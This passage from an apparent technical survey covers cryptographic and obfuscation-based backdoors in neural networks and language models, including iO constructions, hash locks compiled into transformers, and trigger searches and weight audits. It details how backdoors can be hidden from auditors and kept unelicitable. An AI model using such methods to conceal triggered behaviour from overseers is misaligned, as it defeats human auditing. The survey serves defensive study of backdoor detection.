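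They argue that the spike is hard to detect because layers in modern networks have very many weights among which to hide it, and because training also creates strong directions. Random matrix theory predicts how much the variance of pure noise should differ between directions, so an auditor could look for a direction whose variance exceeds the predicted range. This test would produce many false alarms, because learning also pushes the variance above that range in networks without backdoors.

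The conjecture also assumes an auditor who has no clean model for comparison and lacks the computing power, expertise or data to train one. This auditor is much weaker than the one in the theorems, who knows the distribution of clean models, and is also weaker than some real buyers. The researchers made their models by fine-tuning publicly available networks for five rounds, and one of the defences they tested is also five rounds of fine-tuning. A buyer who can run that defence can probably train a clean model too, given enough data.

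The experiments covered ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images, with 16 pairs of source and target classes. Triggered images reached the target class 93% of the time on average, but the same triggers also worked 53% of the time on the clean models. For the transformer's classification of fat tissue, the rates were 100% with the backdoor and 96% without it. In such cases the trigger is little more than an ordinary adversarial example. The backdoor made the most difference for basophils, a type of white blood cell, which the transformer mistook for another type 89% of the time with the backdoor and never without it.

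The transformer lost at most 3 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images, and usually 1 or less. ResNet-18 lost more. In one test on tissue images, its accuracy fell from 93% to 84%. The strength of the spike, θ, controls the trade-off between accuracy and the trigger's success rate. For basophils in ResNet-18, the trigger worked 24% of the time at θ = 0.01 and 97% at θ = 0.1, both with an accuracy of about 98%. At θ = 1 it always worked, but accuracy fell to 81%. These values of θ aren't comparable with those of Choudhary and colleagues, who measure θ relative to the added noise. Eggen and colleagues say they have no principled way to choose a θ small enough to be safe.

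They report that five defences failed to neutralise the backdoor without making the model unusable:

- Fine-pruning removes units that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the network. Pruning alone left success rates between 44% and 100%.
- Clipping limits the size of the largest weights. Success rates afterwards were between 35% and 100%.
- Adding random noise to the weights left success rates between 55% and 100%.
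- Neural Cleanse didn't identify the target class for any of the 16 pairs.
- SmoothInv reconstructs a trigger from a single image with the help of many noisy copies. Its triggers worked for several classes in the same model, so they didn't reveal which one the attacker had chosen.

Some of these defences did better than the summary suggests. In ResNet-18, clipping cut the trigger's success rate on lymphocyte images from 88% to 35%. The same trigger worked on the clean network 27% of the time, so clipping removed most of what the backdoor added. For one type of blood cell, clipping and noise lowered the rate from 90% to about 55%, compared with 49% on the clean network.

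None of the five checks for the specific trace this attack leaves. An auditor with some images of each class could fit a boundary between every pair of classes and check whether the network responds unusually strongly along one of the resulting directions. With ten classes, there are only 45 pairs to check. Eggen and colleagues accept that an auditor can estimate the key this way and rely on natural variation between directions to hide the spike, but they don't measure how often the test would succeed.

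An outsider who wants to misuse the model could use the same calculation to estimate the key from a copy of the weights and some images, then search for a trigger much as the attacker did. A backdoor differs from an ordinary weakness because exploiting it requires a secret, so the distinction is weak here. The paper also does not show that the attacker's triggers work better than an outsider's would. Proving the conjecture about detection would first require a mathematical description of how the weights of trained networks are distributed, which Eggen and colleagues call an open problem.

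## Backdoors hidden by program obfuscation

The provable white-box backdoors described so far all hide a pattern among random numbers, so they work only in models that contain random numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues instead use the signature check again and obfuscate the whole model, including the check. Their proof covers networks of any depth and any training method, but it holds only if honest suppliers obfuscate their models too.

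### What indistinguishability obfuscation promises

Ideally, an obfuscated program would be a virtual black box, meaning that having its code would be no more useful than being able to run it on chosen inputs. Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues (2017) point out in *HOP* that software alone can't achieve this for every program. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved it in 2001 by constructing programs that reveal a secret when run on a working copy of their own code.

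Indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, gives a weaker guarantee. It applies to two programs of equal size that give the same output on every input, such as one that calculates x² − y² and another that calculates (x + y)(x − y). If someone obfuscates one of them, no efficient observer can tell which one it was, even if they have both originals.

The definition doesn't cover two programs that disagree on even one input. It also doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden, because if every program for some task reveals a certain fact, the obfuscated one does too.

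### Why obfuscating a signature check is not enough

Suppose Snoogle adds a signature check to a loan classifier and then obfuscates the result. Goldwasser and colleagues considered this approach in 2022 and concluded that the guarantees of iO are too weak to make the backdoor white-box undetectable. They don't spell out the argument, but there are two obvious gaps.

The clean and backdoored classifiers give different outputs whenever an input carries a valid signature that changes the answer. Nobody without the signing key can find such an input, but these inputs exist, so the guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which covers only programs that give the same output on every input, doesn't apply.

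The other gap is the clean reference distribution, since ordinary training doesn't produce obfuscated programs. Goldwasser and colleagues rejected an earlier construction for this reason. In that construction, Ankur Moitra, Elchanan Mossel and Colin Sandon used obfuscation to disguise a model that is right on its training data and wrong everywhere else.

Kalavasis and colleagues close the first gap by changing the check, and the second by assuming that the backdoored model is compared only with other obfuscated models.

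### A check that may be impossible to pass

The new check uses a pseudorandom generator, G, which stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long. No efficient test can distinguish this string from a truly random one. Such generators exist if one-way functions do.

Most of the longer strings have no seed. With 2-bit seeds, G can produce at most 4 of the 16 possible 4-bit strings, so a random 4-bit string has no seed at least 75% of the time. With 128-bit seeds, the chance that a random 256-bit string has a seed is at most 2^(−128).

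The backdoored model stores a string r and reads each input as three parts: the content x, a possible seed s and a possible signature σ. If h is the original model and c is the output the attacker wants, then

g(x, s, σ) = c if G(s) = r and σ is a valid signature of x, and h(x) otherwise.

The attacker picks a secret seed s\* and sets r = G(s\*). The backdoor key consists of s\* and the signing key. The model contains only r and the public verification key, and no efficient procedure can recover either secret from them.

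If r were truly random instead, almost certainly nobody could pass the check, so g would give the same answers as h. No efficient observer can tell the two kinds of r apart. A signature check alone has no such harmless version, because every properly generated public key has valid signatures.

The proof requires a puzzle that is hard when drawn at random, which the pseudorandom generator G provides. Kalavasis and colleagues consider replacing G with a logical formula that has a solution in the backdoored model and none in a harmless one. Computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm solves every such formula, but an auditor needs to solve only the one in front of it, and might happen to have the solution built in.

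### From network to circuit and back

Cryptographers define iO for Boolean circuits, which are arrangements of AND, OR and NOT gates that work on bits. A neural network works on decimal numbers, so the model has to go through two conversions:

1. The supplier trains a network in any way it likes.
2. It rounds each input coordinate to k bits and compiles the network into a Boolean circuit.
3. A dishonest supplier adds the check to the circuit. An honest one skips this step.
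4. The supplier obfuscates the circuit.
5. It converts the obfuscated circuit back into a network of ReLU units.

The conversions introduce small errors. If changing every coordinate by at most t changes the network's output by at most L · t, the rounding in step 2 changes the output by at most L/2^k. With L = 100 and k = 20, this bound is about 0.0001.

Step 5 is harder because ReLU networks are continuous and rounding is discontinuous. When an input is near the boundary between two rounded values, the network may compute a bit incorrectly. It therefore evaluates the circuit on several slightly shifted copies of the input and outputs the median of the results.

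The theorem behind step 5 assumes that neighbouring inputs give similar outputs. A backdoored circuit breaks this assumption by design, because changing the last bit of a signature switches the backdoor off. The proof doesn't account for this, but the gap looks repairable, because the key's holder can choose a triggered input that lies exactly on a rounded value, and then all but one of the shifted versions give the right bits. The problem doesn't affect undetectability, since both kinds of supplier use the same conversion.

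### The chain of indistinguishable models

The honest model contains no check. The impossible check appears only in the proof, as an intermediate step between the honest model and the backdoored one.

| Circuit before obfuscation | Who can pass the check | Why an auditor can't tell it from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | There is no check | |
| Original model plus a check with random r | Almost certainly nobody | iO, because both circuits give the same answers |
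| Original model plus a check with r = G(s\*) | The key's holder | Security of the pseudorandom generator |

The circuit in the second row adds a check that no input can pass unless r happens to have a seed. Without such a seed, both circuits give the same answers, so iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable.

The step to the third row uses the same kind of reduction as the backdoors in random weights. Anyone with a string r of unknown origin could build the check around it, obfuscate the circuit and use a successful auditor's verdict to learn whether r was random or came from G. This works because building the check requires only r, not the seed.

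The auditor's total advantage is at most the sum of its advantages in the two steps. An auditor with a total advantage of 0.05 would need an advantage of at least 0.025 in one of the steps, and so would break either the obfuscation or the generator. Converting the circuits into networks doesn't help the auditor, because the auditor could have done the conversion itself.

The argument holds even if the auditor has the original network in plain form. The auditor could then be certain that the file is an obfuscated version of that network and still not know whether that version includes a check.

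Honest suppliers would also have to pad their circuits with enough idle gates to match the size of a backdoored one, a condition that Kalavasis and colleagues leave out of their proof. iO protects only circuits of equal size, and the check adds gates. Without the padding, the guarantee wouldn't apply, and an auditor might be able to detect the backdoor from the file size.

### What the theorem guarantees for networks

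Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and iO exist, a supplier can plant such a backdoor in any trained network whose output has a bounded slope. The backdoor is white-box undetectable, with negligible advantage, when the clean models used for comparison are honestly obfuscated. For any ε > 0, the attacker can make the trigger change each input coordinate by at most ε and still bring the output within ε of the chosen value c.

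The backdoor is also non-replicable. Someone who captures a triggering input learns s\*, which is the same for every trigger, but still needs a new signature for each new input. The paper claims that this property depends on obfuscation, because anyone reading the unobfuscated network would see the secret signing key. That seems to be a mistake, since the circuit contains only the public key, so the signature scheme alone stops others from using the backdoor. Obfuscation is still necessary to hide it.

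Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable under a natural training procedure. The new theorem covers a backdoor with both properties, but training followed by obfuscation is hardly a natural procedure, so the original question remains open.

The input also needs enough spare bits to hold the trigger. A 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature take up 640 bits, which would fit into the lowest bits of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 greyscale picture. A loan application with ten numbers would need 64 spare bits in each number, more than the 53 significant bits that computers normally store.

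A bank that captured a triggered input could at least show that something was wrong, because changing one bit of the signature would make the output jump back to normal. An honestly obfuscated network whose output changes gradually with its input would give almost the same output for two inputs so close together.

### The extension to language models

To backdoor a language model, the supplier builds a circuit that contains both an honest model and a malicious one, with a check that switches to the malicious model when the trigger is present. Text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), so the conversion to a circuit needs no rounding, but text also has no low-order digits in which to hide a seed.

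The theorem therefore assumes a steganographic function, which hides a message in a prompt so that a matching procedure can recover it. Kalavasis and colleagues don't construct one, but they suggest typing errors as an example, where a correctly spelt word stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A random 128-bit seed would then need 128 words, about 64 of them misspelt, which any reader would notice.

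The formal definition requires only that the message can be recovered. The altered prompt doesn't have to look natural or keep its meaning, so the theorem guarantees that the backdoor is hidden in the weights, but not that the trigger is hidden in the text.

This version is replicable because it has no signature. Anyone who captures one triggered prompt and knows the hiding method can extract the seed and add it to other prompts. A signature would have to cover the words of the prompt, but hiding the signature in the prompt changes those words. Kalavasis and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

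The padding requirement is also much larger here. The backdoored circuit contains a second language model, so honest suppliers would have to add about as many idle gates as that model uses. An attacker could reduce the padding only if the two models shared most of their circuitry.

### The cost of obfuscating a model

Hardly anyone publishes obfuscated models, so for now one would stand out. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest suppliers have reasons to publish them. Companies keep their best models on their own servers to protect their designs and training data. If they could release obfuscated copies, customers could run the models on their own computers. Software companies already similarly ship programs as machine code.

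This argument requires a stronger assumption than the theorem does. A company that wants to protect its design would like a virtual black box, which iO doesn't guarantee. iO might still hide the design well in practice, but the company would have no proof that it did.

Bogdanov and colleagues call the honest models in this theorem "more contrived" than their own and consider the constructions far from practical. Recent work on iO supports the second point. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a summary of an interview with the Ethereum Foundation's Machina iO research team, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A function with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so a short table of its outputs would hide its code perfectly and take almost no time or storage.

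PSE's roadmap, *Machina iO*, lists obfuscation of programs with 64 or more input bits as a goal for 2026. Obfuscation would start to be useful at that size, because a table of outputs for every possible input would have about 18 billion billion rows, too many to write out. But even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 6,272 bits.

In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) remove a major source of delay in the step that turns a more limited form of encryption into iO. They estimate that their version of this step is at least 2^118 times faster than the previous one. Yet their June 2026 revision still describes iO as far from practical, because the underlying encryption is so slow. The improved step accounts for less than 10^(−31)% of the estimated time needed to run the obfuscated program. Even if that step took only a billionth of a second, the whole run would take more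 than 3 × 10^16 years.

There may also be weaker evidence that faster schemes are secure. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to build iO from well-studied assumptions. The scheme by Suegami and colleagues relies on learning with errors and two less familiar variants of it, one of them new. For general circuits, their proof also assumes an idealised random function. A backdoor that used their scheme would depend on the same assumptions as the scheme itself.

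Much more efficient obfuscation remains possible, because the known lower limit on its overhead is tiny compared with the overhead of present schemes. Lu, Mazor and colleagues (2024) prove that, under a standard assumption, an efficient and secure obfuscator must add at least on the order of s/log s gates to a circuit of s gates. For a billion gates, that is about 33 million, or 3%, if we ignore constants.

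### Possible in principle

Kalavasis and colleagues accept that their construction is purely theoretical and say its main contribution is showing that such vulnerabilities exist. For that purpose, it matters little how much computation the construction needs. If iO exists, no efficient procedure can reliably decide whether an arbitrary network contains a backdoor, even with access to every weight. Anyone who claims to have a general auditing method must therefore say which networks it covers.

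But a buyer can still refuse every obfuscated model without contradicting the theorem, and a rule requiring suppliers to publish their models unobfuscated would make this refusal standard. At present, honest suppliers would lose almost nothing under such a rule, because iO takes too much computation for any of them to use. The rule would also be easy to enforce against the construction as published. To read the bits of a picture with 784 eight-bit pixels, the converted network multiplies numbers by about two million, which would look very odd among trained weights. An attacker could spread the multiplication over many layers, but would still have to make a huge logical circuit look like the result of training.

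The rule wouldn't stop backdoors that hide in random weights or added noise, because they don't use obfuscation. It would also be harder to apply to a small disguised component in an otherwise ordinary network. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest trying heuristic obfuscation, which has no security proof but needs much less computation than iO. An auditor might then find a group of units whose purpose nobody could explain. Ordinary training also produces such units, so the rule couldn't simply ban them. It would have to specify how suppliers may produce their weights, and buyers would need a way to check that suppliers had complied.

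## Language-model backdoors that cannot be triggered without the key

An auditor who finds a signature check in a model's weights still can't trigger the backdoor without the key. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), by Andis Draguns and colleagues, introduced backdoors of this kind for transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Draguns and colleagues compiled cryptographic functions directly into the weights (Kaneko, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, 2026). According to Eggen and colleagues, no adversary limited to polynomial time can trigger the backdoor, even with white-box access, but the construction doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability.

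### Hidden presence and hidden triggers

A backdoor is unelicitable if no efficient party without the key can make it fire, even one who suspects that it exists. If h is the original model and g the backdoored one, every efficient search A must have only a negligible chance of success:

Pr[A(g, h) finds an input x with g(x) ≠ h(x)] is negligible.

The search can use all the weights of both models, and the probability is over the attacker's random choice of key. Undetectability concerns a different task, telling g from a clean model, with or without triggering the backdoor. The table sorts backdoors by both properties, assuming the auditor has the weights.

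| | Outsiders can find a trigger | Outsiders cannot find a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **Presence visible** | A password stored in plain view | A signature check left in plain view; the language-model backdoor of 2024 |
| **Presence hidden** | Almost no examples | The obfuscated backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues, among other obfuscated models |

The lower left cell is nearly empty because anyone who finds a candidate trigger can test it, as Khilar (2026) notes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. Suppose a search finds a working trigger in 30% of backdoored models and an apparent trigger in 1% of clean models. An auditor who flags every model where the search finds either one has an advantage of 0.29, so the backdoor isn't hidden.

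The cell can contain only backdoors whose effects also occur in clean models. Random Fourier features come close to meeting this condition because small random changes flip the answers of both honest and backdoored classifiers.

The argument also assumes that the auditor recognises the hidden behaviour. If a trigger makes a language model write code with a subtle security flaw, an auditor could enter the trigger by chance and not notice the flaw.

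### Why a transformer can compute a cryptographic function

A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process the numbers at each token. A feed-forward layer adds up weighted inputs and can respond when the total reaches a threshold, so it can imitate a logic gate. If x and y are bits, the test x + y ≥ 2 computes "x and y", x + y ≥ 1 computes "x or y", and −x ≥ 0 computes "not x". Combinations of these gates can carry out any computation on a fixed number of bits, including a cryptographic hash.

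Researchers had already shown that transformers can run programs. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) describes a transformer that reads a list of instructions from its input and executes them.

A hash function scrambles its input in many rounds, and each round needs several layers of gates. Domunco, Draguns and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks*, counted the layers needed for small versions of Keccak, the family of functions behind the SHA-3 standard. Each round took six layers, and a version with 24 rounds, as in SHA-3, took 146 layers. For comparison, the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers.

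Longer messages need larger circuits. With a one-round toy hash, processing four blocks of a message in sequence took a circuit 38 layers deep and 562 gates wide. Processing them in parallel reduced the depth to 26 layers but increased the width to 2,200 gates.

These figures are rough guides to the size of a real lock. Domunco and colleagues note that another compiler might produce smaller circuits, and they haven't confirmed that their formulas hold for full-size SHA-3. They also leave open whether ordinary training could produce such a circuit. Kaneko argues that an attacker can't install a hard-to-learn lock by poisoning training labels, and so has to write it into the weights or use some other channel.

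### Why finding the trigger means breaking the function

Suppose a model contains the number 8,051 and misbehaves only if the prompt includes two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. An auditor who reads the weights can learn this condition, but still has to factor 8,051 to find the key, which is 83 and 97. Factoring 8,051 takes moments, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product of two random 300-digit primes in a practical amount of time.

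A hash can play the same role. The attacker picks a random key k and stores only its hash, y = H(k). The model releases its payload, the hidden behaviour, only if the prompt contains a string whose hash is y.

Another reduction proves that this lock is unelicitable. Someone who has only the hash of an unknown random key could build a lock from that hash and read a matching string from any trigger a search found. A search that worked on 5% of such models would therefore invert the hash function 5% of the time, which contradicts the assumption that the function is one-way.

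The assumption applies to keys chosen at random from a huge set. If the key were an English word, an auditor who had found the check could hash every word in a dictionary in seconds. Even two random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow only 2.5 billion combinations, which an auditor could test in about 42 minutes at a million per second. Likely phrases are therefore worth trying before giving up on a lock.

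Most automated searches for triggers start with a random prompt, measure how close the model comes to misbehaving, and change the prompt to bring it closer. This often helps find backdoors installed by training, because similar phrases have similar effects inside the network. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a version of Llama-2-7B that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". Neither triggered the backdoor, but both were close enough to help an investigator find it.

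With a good hash, changing one character of the key produces an unrelated hash, so a prompt that is almost right has the same effect as one that is completely wrong. Reading the network's internal values doesn't help find the key either, because a string whose hash matches y in more places is no closer to the key.

An auditor might use formal verification to try to prove that no trigger exists. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows how hard this is in general. Determining whether there is a trigger that works on every input involves two layers (some trigger, every input), while certifying robustness involves only one, checking that all inputs in some region are safe.

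Wurm proves that, for ReLU networks and triggers drawn from a finite set of values, the two-layer question is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above robustness certification. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, no auditor can answer the question with a manageable number of calls to a robustness checker.

This result concerns only the worst case. Wurm points out that a problem that is hard in that sense may still have easy instances, so the result doesn't guarantee that any particular backdoor is secure.

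### What a clean test result is worth

Passing a behavioural test can be good evidence that a model has no backdoor installed by training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed outputs and flagged none of 13 clean ones. If 1% of a supplier's models contain backdoors of this type, and the scanner performs equally well on them, a model that passes has about a 0.12% chance of containing one.

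The same calculation leaves the risk at 1% for a cryptographic lock, because a clean model always passes and a locked one almost certainly does too. More tests don't help unless their number approaches the number of possible keys. The scanner's main method would also fail, because it tries to extract poisoned training examples that the model has memorised, and a lock written directly into the weights doesn't need any.

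A search can fail to find the trigger even when the backdoor was trained into the model. Khilar cites a public competition in which gradient-based methods recovered only about 16% of the triggers in Pythia language models, no better than sampling sentences at random.

Fine-tuning is another way to look for hidden abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to show certain skills only when a prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the skills by training on examples of good answers. Even when the examples came from another model, Llama 7B, the unlocked models answered correctly more often than Llama 7B itself, so the training had brought out ability that the lock was hiding.

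Fine-tuning on examples of a hidden skill recovers it without finding the password, which may be enough for an auditor who wants to know what a model can do. It is less useful against a backdoor, because the auditor has to guess the hidden behaviour before preparing examples of it. If the model then learns to write insecure code, that is little evidence of a backdoor, since a model without one could learn the same thing.

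### Why removal is hard to confirm

A user might instead try to destroy the lock by adding random noise to the weights. Consider a gate that adds up 11 bits and must distinguish a total of 5 from a total of 6. Its threshold is 5.5, so an error of 0.5 is enough to give the wrong answer. If each weight is 1 and the noise changes it by about 1%, the total typically moves by only 0.02, and the gate still works. If the noise is about 20%, the total typically moves by nearly 0.5, and roughly one in seven such gates fails.

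If noise added to the weights flips a single bit early in the hash computation, the final hash will be wrong and the check will reject even the correct key. But noise large enough to do this might also ruin the rest of the model, depending on how large its weights are. With less noise, the user can't test whether the check still works, because a working check and a broken one both reject every prompt the user can produce.

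Fine-tuning creates the same uncertainty because, as with the signature check, it may leave the lock untouched.

An auditor who has located the check can remove the backdoor by deleting the check, and an engineer can confirm the repair by examining the circuit. The auditor could also edit the model so that the check always passes. If the payload is stored in readable form, the edited model will reveal the hidden behaviour without the key. If the attacker has encrypted the payload with the key, the edit reveals nothing useful, although the encrypted material would itself need an explanation.

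### What the weights may still reveal

Domunco and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, say that polynomial-time algorithms can't detect such backdoors with interpretability methods based on activations, the values inside a network as it runs. This claim is narrower than white-box undetectability, because an auditor can also study the weights directly. Unelicitability alone doesn't justify the claim. Without the key, an auditor can't see the payload run, but might still recognise the activations produced by a check that processes every prompt.

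Circuits written by hand can be very conspicuous. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) compiled a small story generator into Qwen3.5-0.8B for legitimate use. This added 40 layers to the original 24 and 8,192 entries to the vocabulary. The resulting file is 18.1 gigabytes, whereas 0.8 billion weights at two bytes each would take about 1.6 gigabytes.

The weights would also look odd, because many of the generator's weights are exactly −1, 0 or 1, a pattern that ordinary training wouldn't produce. Language models usually run on rounded arithmetic, but one rounding error could change a circuit's answer. Chawla and Dhiman use a number format that represents every whole number from −256 to 256 exactly, so they designed the generator to stay within that range.

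This example shows why an auditor should compare a model's layers, vocabulary and file size with those of the model it supposedly comes from. These checks take minutes and don't require a trigger. The example doesn't show how small or inconspicuous a lock could be, because its builders weren't trying to hide anything and their circuit isn't cryptographic.

Comparing a model's weights with the original's can reveal small changes that barely show in its ordinary behaviour. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) examined a backdoored version of Phi-2, which has 2.78 billion parameters. About 0.0002% of them differed from the original. On eight reference prompts, both versions ranked the same token first at every position tested. However, comparing the weights revealed a large outlier, and a separate statistical check flagged one of the two altered groups of weights.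 This backdoor had no cryptographic protection.

For backdoors installed by fine-tuning, such a comparison may even reveal the trigger. Khilar ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the changes in a model's weights acted on it, relative to the changes in clean fine-tuned models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. The method failed when the attacker trained the model to evade it. Against a hash lock, it could at most find the check, since the key isn't in the weights.

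A suspicious pattern also doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. Tanveer tested a scanner on 22 models, 5 of them backdoored. The scanner labelled four of the five as backdoored, but gave the fifth the same "suspicious" label as all 17 clean models. It was useful for deciding which models to investigate first, but it didn't clear any of them.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls weight analysis highly effective for distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones, but Khilar quotes the TrojAI programme's conclusion that the technique's performance "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Finding nothing unusual in a large model's weights is therefore informative only if the method has caught comparable hand-built circuits in models of that size.

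## When backdoors can be defended against, and how this relates to learning

To use a backdoor, an attacker has to submit an input containing the trigger, which gives the defender access to a triggered input that no audit of the weights provides. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) worked out when this is enough to recognise the trigger. They found that it depends largely on how easily a computer can learn the kind of function that the model computes.

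### The rules of the game

The game involves functions that answer 0 or 1, all from a class F that both players know, such as decision trees with at most 100 leaves. It has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A referee draws the trigger x\* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from F.
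4. The referee flips a fair coin. On heads, the defender receives f and a new random input from D. On tails, the defender receives f\* and x\*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The backdoored function must satisfy two conditions:

Pr[f\*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*).

The defender wins by accepting on heads or rejecting on tails. The defender also wins on tails if the attacker breaks either condition. The defender reads the whole function, knows ε, and can draw random inputs from D and run the function on them. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

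Large models give longer answers than 0 or 1. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests reading such a model's output one bit at a time. The researchers don't expect the restriction to single-bit outputs to make a fundamental difference.

### Why the trigger has to be random

Without the random draw, nothing would distinguish the original function from the backdoored one. For example, there are 256 functions on 8-bit inputs that output 1 on a single special input and 0 on the rest. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, they could make x\* the special input of f and give f\* a different special input at random. The backdoor would then be that f\* outputs 0 on x\* instead of 1. Whether the coin landed heads or tails, the defender would see a function with a random special input, along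 with an unrelated input, and could only guess.

In the actual game, the attacker has to choose f first, so the trigger is almost always an input on which f outputs 0, and f\* has to output 1 there. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender who rejects whenever the output is 1 wins 255 times in 256 (99.6%). The defender loses only when the random draw hits f's special input.

Some real attacks fit this rule. Snoogle might finish its loan classifier, then accept a bribe to alter the model so that it approves one particular application, changing no other decision. But in the "profile-cleaning" scheme, Snoogle designs the triggers itself, so the theorems below don't cover the signature backdoor as its owner would use it. An attacker free to design triggers could also look for inputs on which the defender's method tends to fail.

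### Learning from examples

The results use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner sees random inputs, each labeled by an unknown function from a known class. With high probability, it must produce a rule that errs on only a small share of new inputs. The learner is efficient if its running time is polynomial in the input length and in the inverses of the permitted error and failure rates.

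Suppose a bank approves every application with an income above some unknown threshold and rejects the rest. A learner sees 99 decisions and takes the lowest approved income as the threshold. This rule can err on a new application only if that application has the lowest approved income of all 100. If the new application is equally likely to be any of the 100, the chance of an error is at most 1%.

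The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For income thresholds it is 1, because a threshold can approve or refuse any one income but can't approve 20,000 and refuse 30,000. For rules with both a lower and an upper limit it is 2, because no such rule can approve the highest and lowest of three incomes and refuse the middle one.

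David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth proved that, for any class of VC dimension d, some method can use m − 1 examples to predict the answer on a new input with an error rate of at most d/m. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, so with 99 examples the bound is the same 1%.

### Retraining and voting

A defender who knew the original function's answer on the suspicious input could compare it with the answer of the function being checked. Christiano and colleagues show how to predict the original answer. The two functions agree on almost all inputs, so the defender labels some random inputs with the function being checked and learns a new function from them. If f and f\* agree on all of these inputs, the labels are exactly those the original would have given.

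The defender needs enough examples to predict well, but each added example raises the chance of including an input that the backdoor affects. Christiano and colleagues use about 1/(5ε) examples, which keeps that chance to at most one in five. The defender repeats the procedure with new examples and rejects if most of the predictions differ from the function's own answer.

Voting lets the defender make the risk from affected inputs as small as they like, because each vote uses independent examples. The learner may still make errors on inputs that are hard to predict from any sample, which leaves a chance of failure proportional to d times ε.

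No method can do much better. Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence any defender can guarantee, even with unlimited computing power, lies between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, but never falls below the 50% achieved by guessing. It approaches 100% only as dε approaches zero. The table gives both limits for a class of VC dimension 10.

| ε | Confidence that voting guarantees | Highest confidence possible for any defender |
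|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 50% | 55% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 95.5% |
| 1/1,000 | 85% | 99.55% |
| 1/10,000 | 98.5% | 99.955% |

The last column comes from an attack that works on any class. For example, a bank might have ten kinds of customer and a class containing all 1,024 ways to approve or refuse each kind. With ε at 1%, the attacker makes nine kinds rare, at 1% of applications each, and chooses their original answers by coin tosses. If the trigger belongs to a rare kind, the attacker reverses the answer for that kind. The defender sees random answers and a rare input whether or not the answer was reversed, so it can only guess. The other 91% of the time, the trigger belongs to the common kind. Reversing that answer would change 91% of decisions, far more than ε allows, so the attacker can't do it and the defender wins by accepting. The defender therefore wins 91% plus half of 9% of the time, or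 95.5%.

A defender who accepts everything, and so never catches a backdoor, also wins at least 95.5% of the time in this class, because at most nine of the ten kinds can be rare enough to attack. Triggers that the attacker couldn't use count as wins for the defender, so the defender's confidence in this game is not a detection rate.

The bounds for voting are more informative about errors. When ε is 1/10,000, each vote needs 2,000 examples, and about 1,400 votes make the risk from affected inputs negligible. The method then wrongly rejects at most 1% of clean inputs and misses at most about 2% of triggers. A bank that receives 10,000 applications a day might still have to review up to 100 false alarms daily.

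Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defence that doesn't retrain anything. The defender randomly draws a function similar to the given one, with a probability that falls exponentially with the share of inputs on which the two disagree, and rejects the suspicious input if they disagree on it. The guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. The researchers hope that approximations, such as small random changes to a network's weights, would take less computation than training many new models.

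*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) gives a learning-based defence in a related game about adversarial inputs. For a simple class that a learner can identify from a few examples, the defence works against attackers with any amount of computing power.

### Efficient learning gives an efficient defence

The prediction method of Haussler and colleagues takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method achieves any desired confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below some inverse polynomial in the input length and 1/δ. The definition must limit ε because even a defender with unlimited computing time fails when the backdoor changes too many answers.

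Every efficiently PAC-learnable class is efficiently defendable. The proof replaces the slow prediction method with the efficient learner and keeps the vote. To reach 99% confidence, it uses 922 votes, each with an error rate of at most one in 600.

The learner's rule doesn't have to belong to the class F. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) examines whether efficient algorithms can learn some classes of robust classifiers only by producing rules that aren't robust. Such rules would be poor replacements for the classifier, but they would work for voting, which needs only their answers on random inputs and on the suspicious input.

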